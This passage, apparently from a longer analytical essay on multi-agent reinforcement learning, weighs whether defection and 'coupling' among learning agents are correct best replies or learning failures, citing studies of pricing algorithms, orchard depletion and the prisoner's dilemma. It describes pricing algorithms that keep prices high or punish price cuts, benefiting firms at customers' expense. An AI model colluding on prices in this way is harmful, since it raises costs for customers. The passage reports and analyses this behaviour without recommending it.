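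This makes it hard to call defection and coupling both correct, or both mistaken, by the same standard. If a policy is correct whenever it is the best reply to a fixed partner, mutual defection is correct and coupling is a mistake. Mutual defection is the failure if we instead judge the agents by what they earn, while coupling benefits the firms at their customers' expense.

The remedy also depends on whether the behavior is a learning failure or a correct answer. Banchio and Mantegazza argue that coupling exposes a gap in competition policy, because it can keep prices high without any scheme of reward and punishment. A market designer can remove coupling with the extra feedback described earlier, but that feedback would not necessarily stop algorithms that punish price cuts, because for them a high price can be a best reply.

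### What each side would have to concede

Those who call defection correct cannot also claim that selfish learners reliably find their best reply. If an agent would gain by cleaning when no one else does, then it is a mistake, even on purely selfish grounds, for every agent to stop cleaning. A naive learner also doesn't fully maximise its own return in repeated play, because it ignores a way of influencing its partner that would increase that return.

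Better learning sometimes produces more defection, which makes it hard to call defection a failure of learning. A selfish agent has no reason to cooperate in a single-round prisoner's dilemma or to pull the lever in Escape Room, however well it learns. Coupled learners compete once they estimate all their actions equally well, and Perolat and colleagues' agents depleted the orchard as they got better at picking. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one agent can't reach mutual cooperation unless its partner also changes its behavior.

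Even if coupling is a mistake, as some economists say, the firms can profit from it. Calling it genuine collusion would require evidence of punishment as well as high prices, a test Frick's deep learners often failed.

A purely descriptive approach avoids these concessions only while it makes no recommendations. Leibo and colleagues suggest using simulations like theirs to study outside interventions and inform policy. Anyone who uses them this way has to decide which outcomes are better, and for whom.
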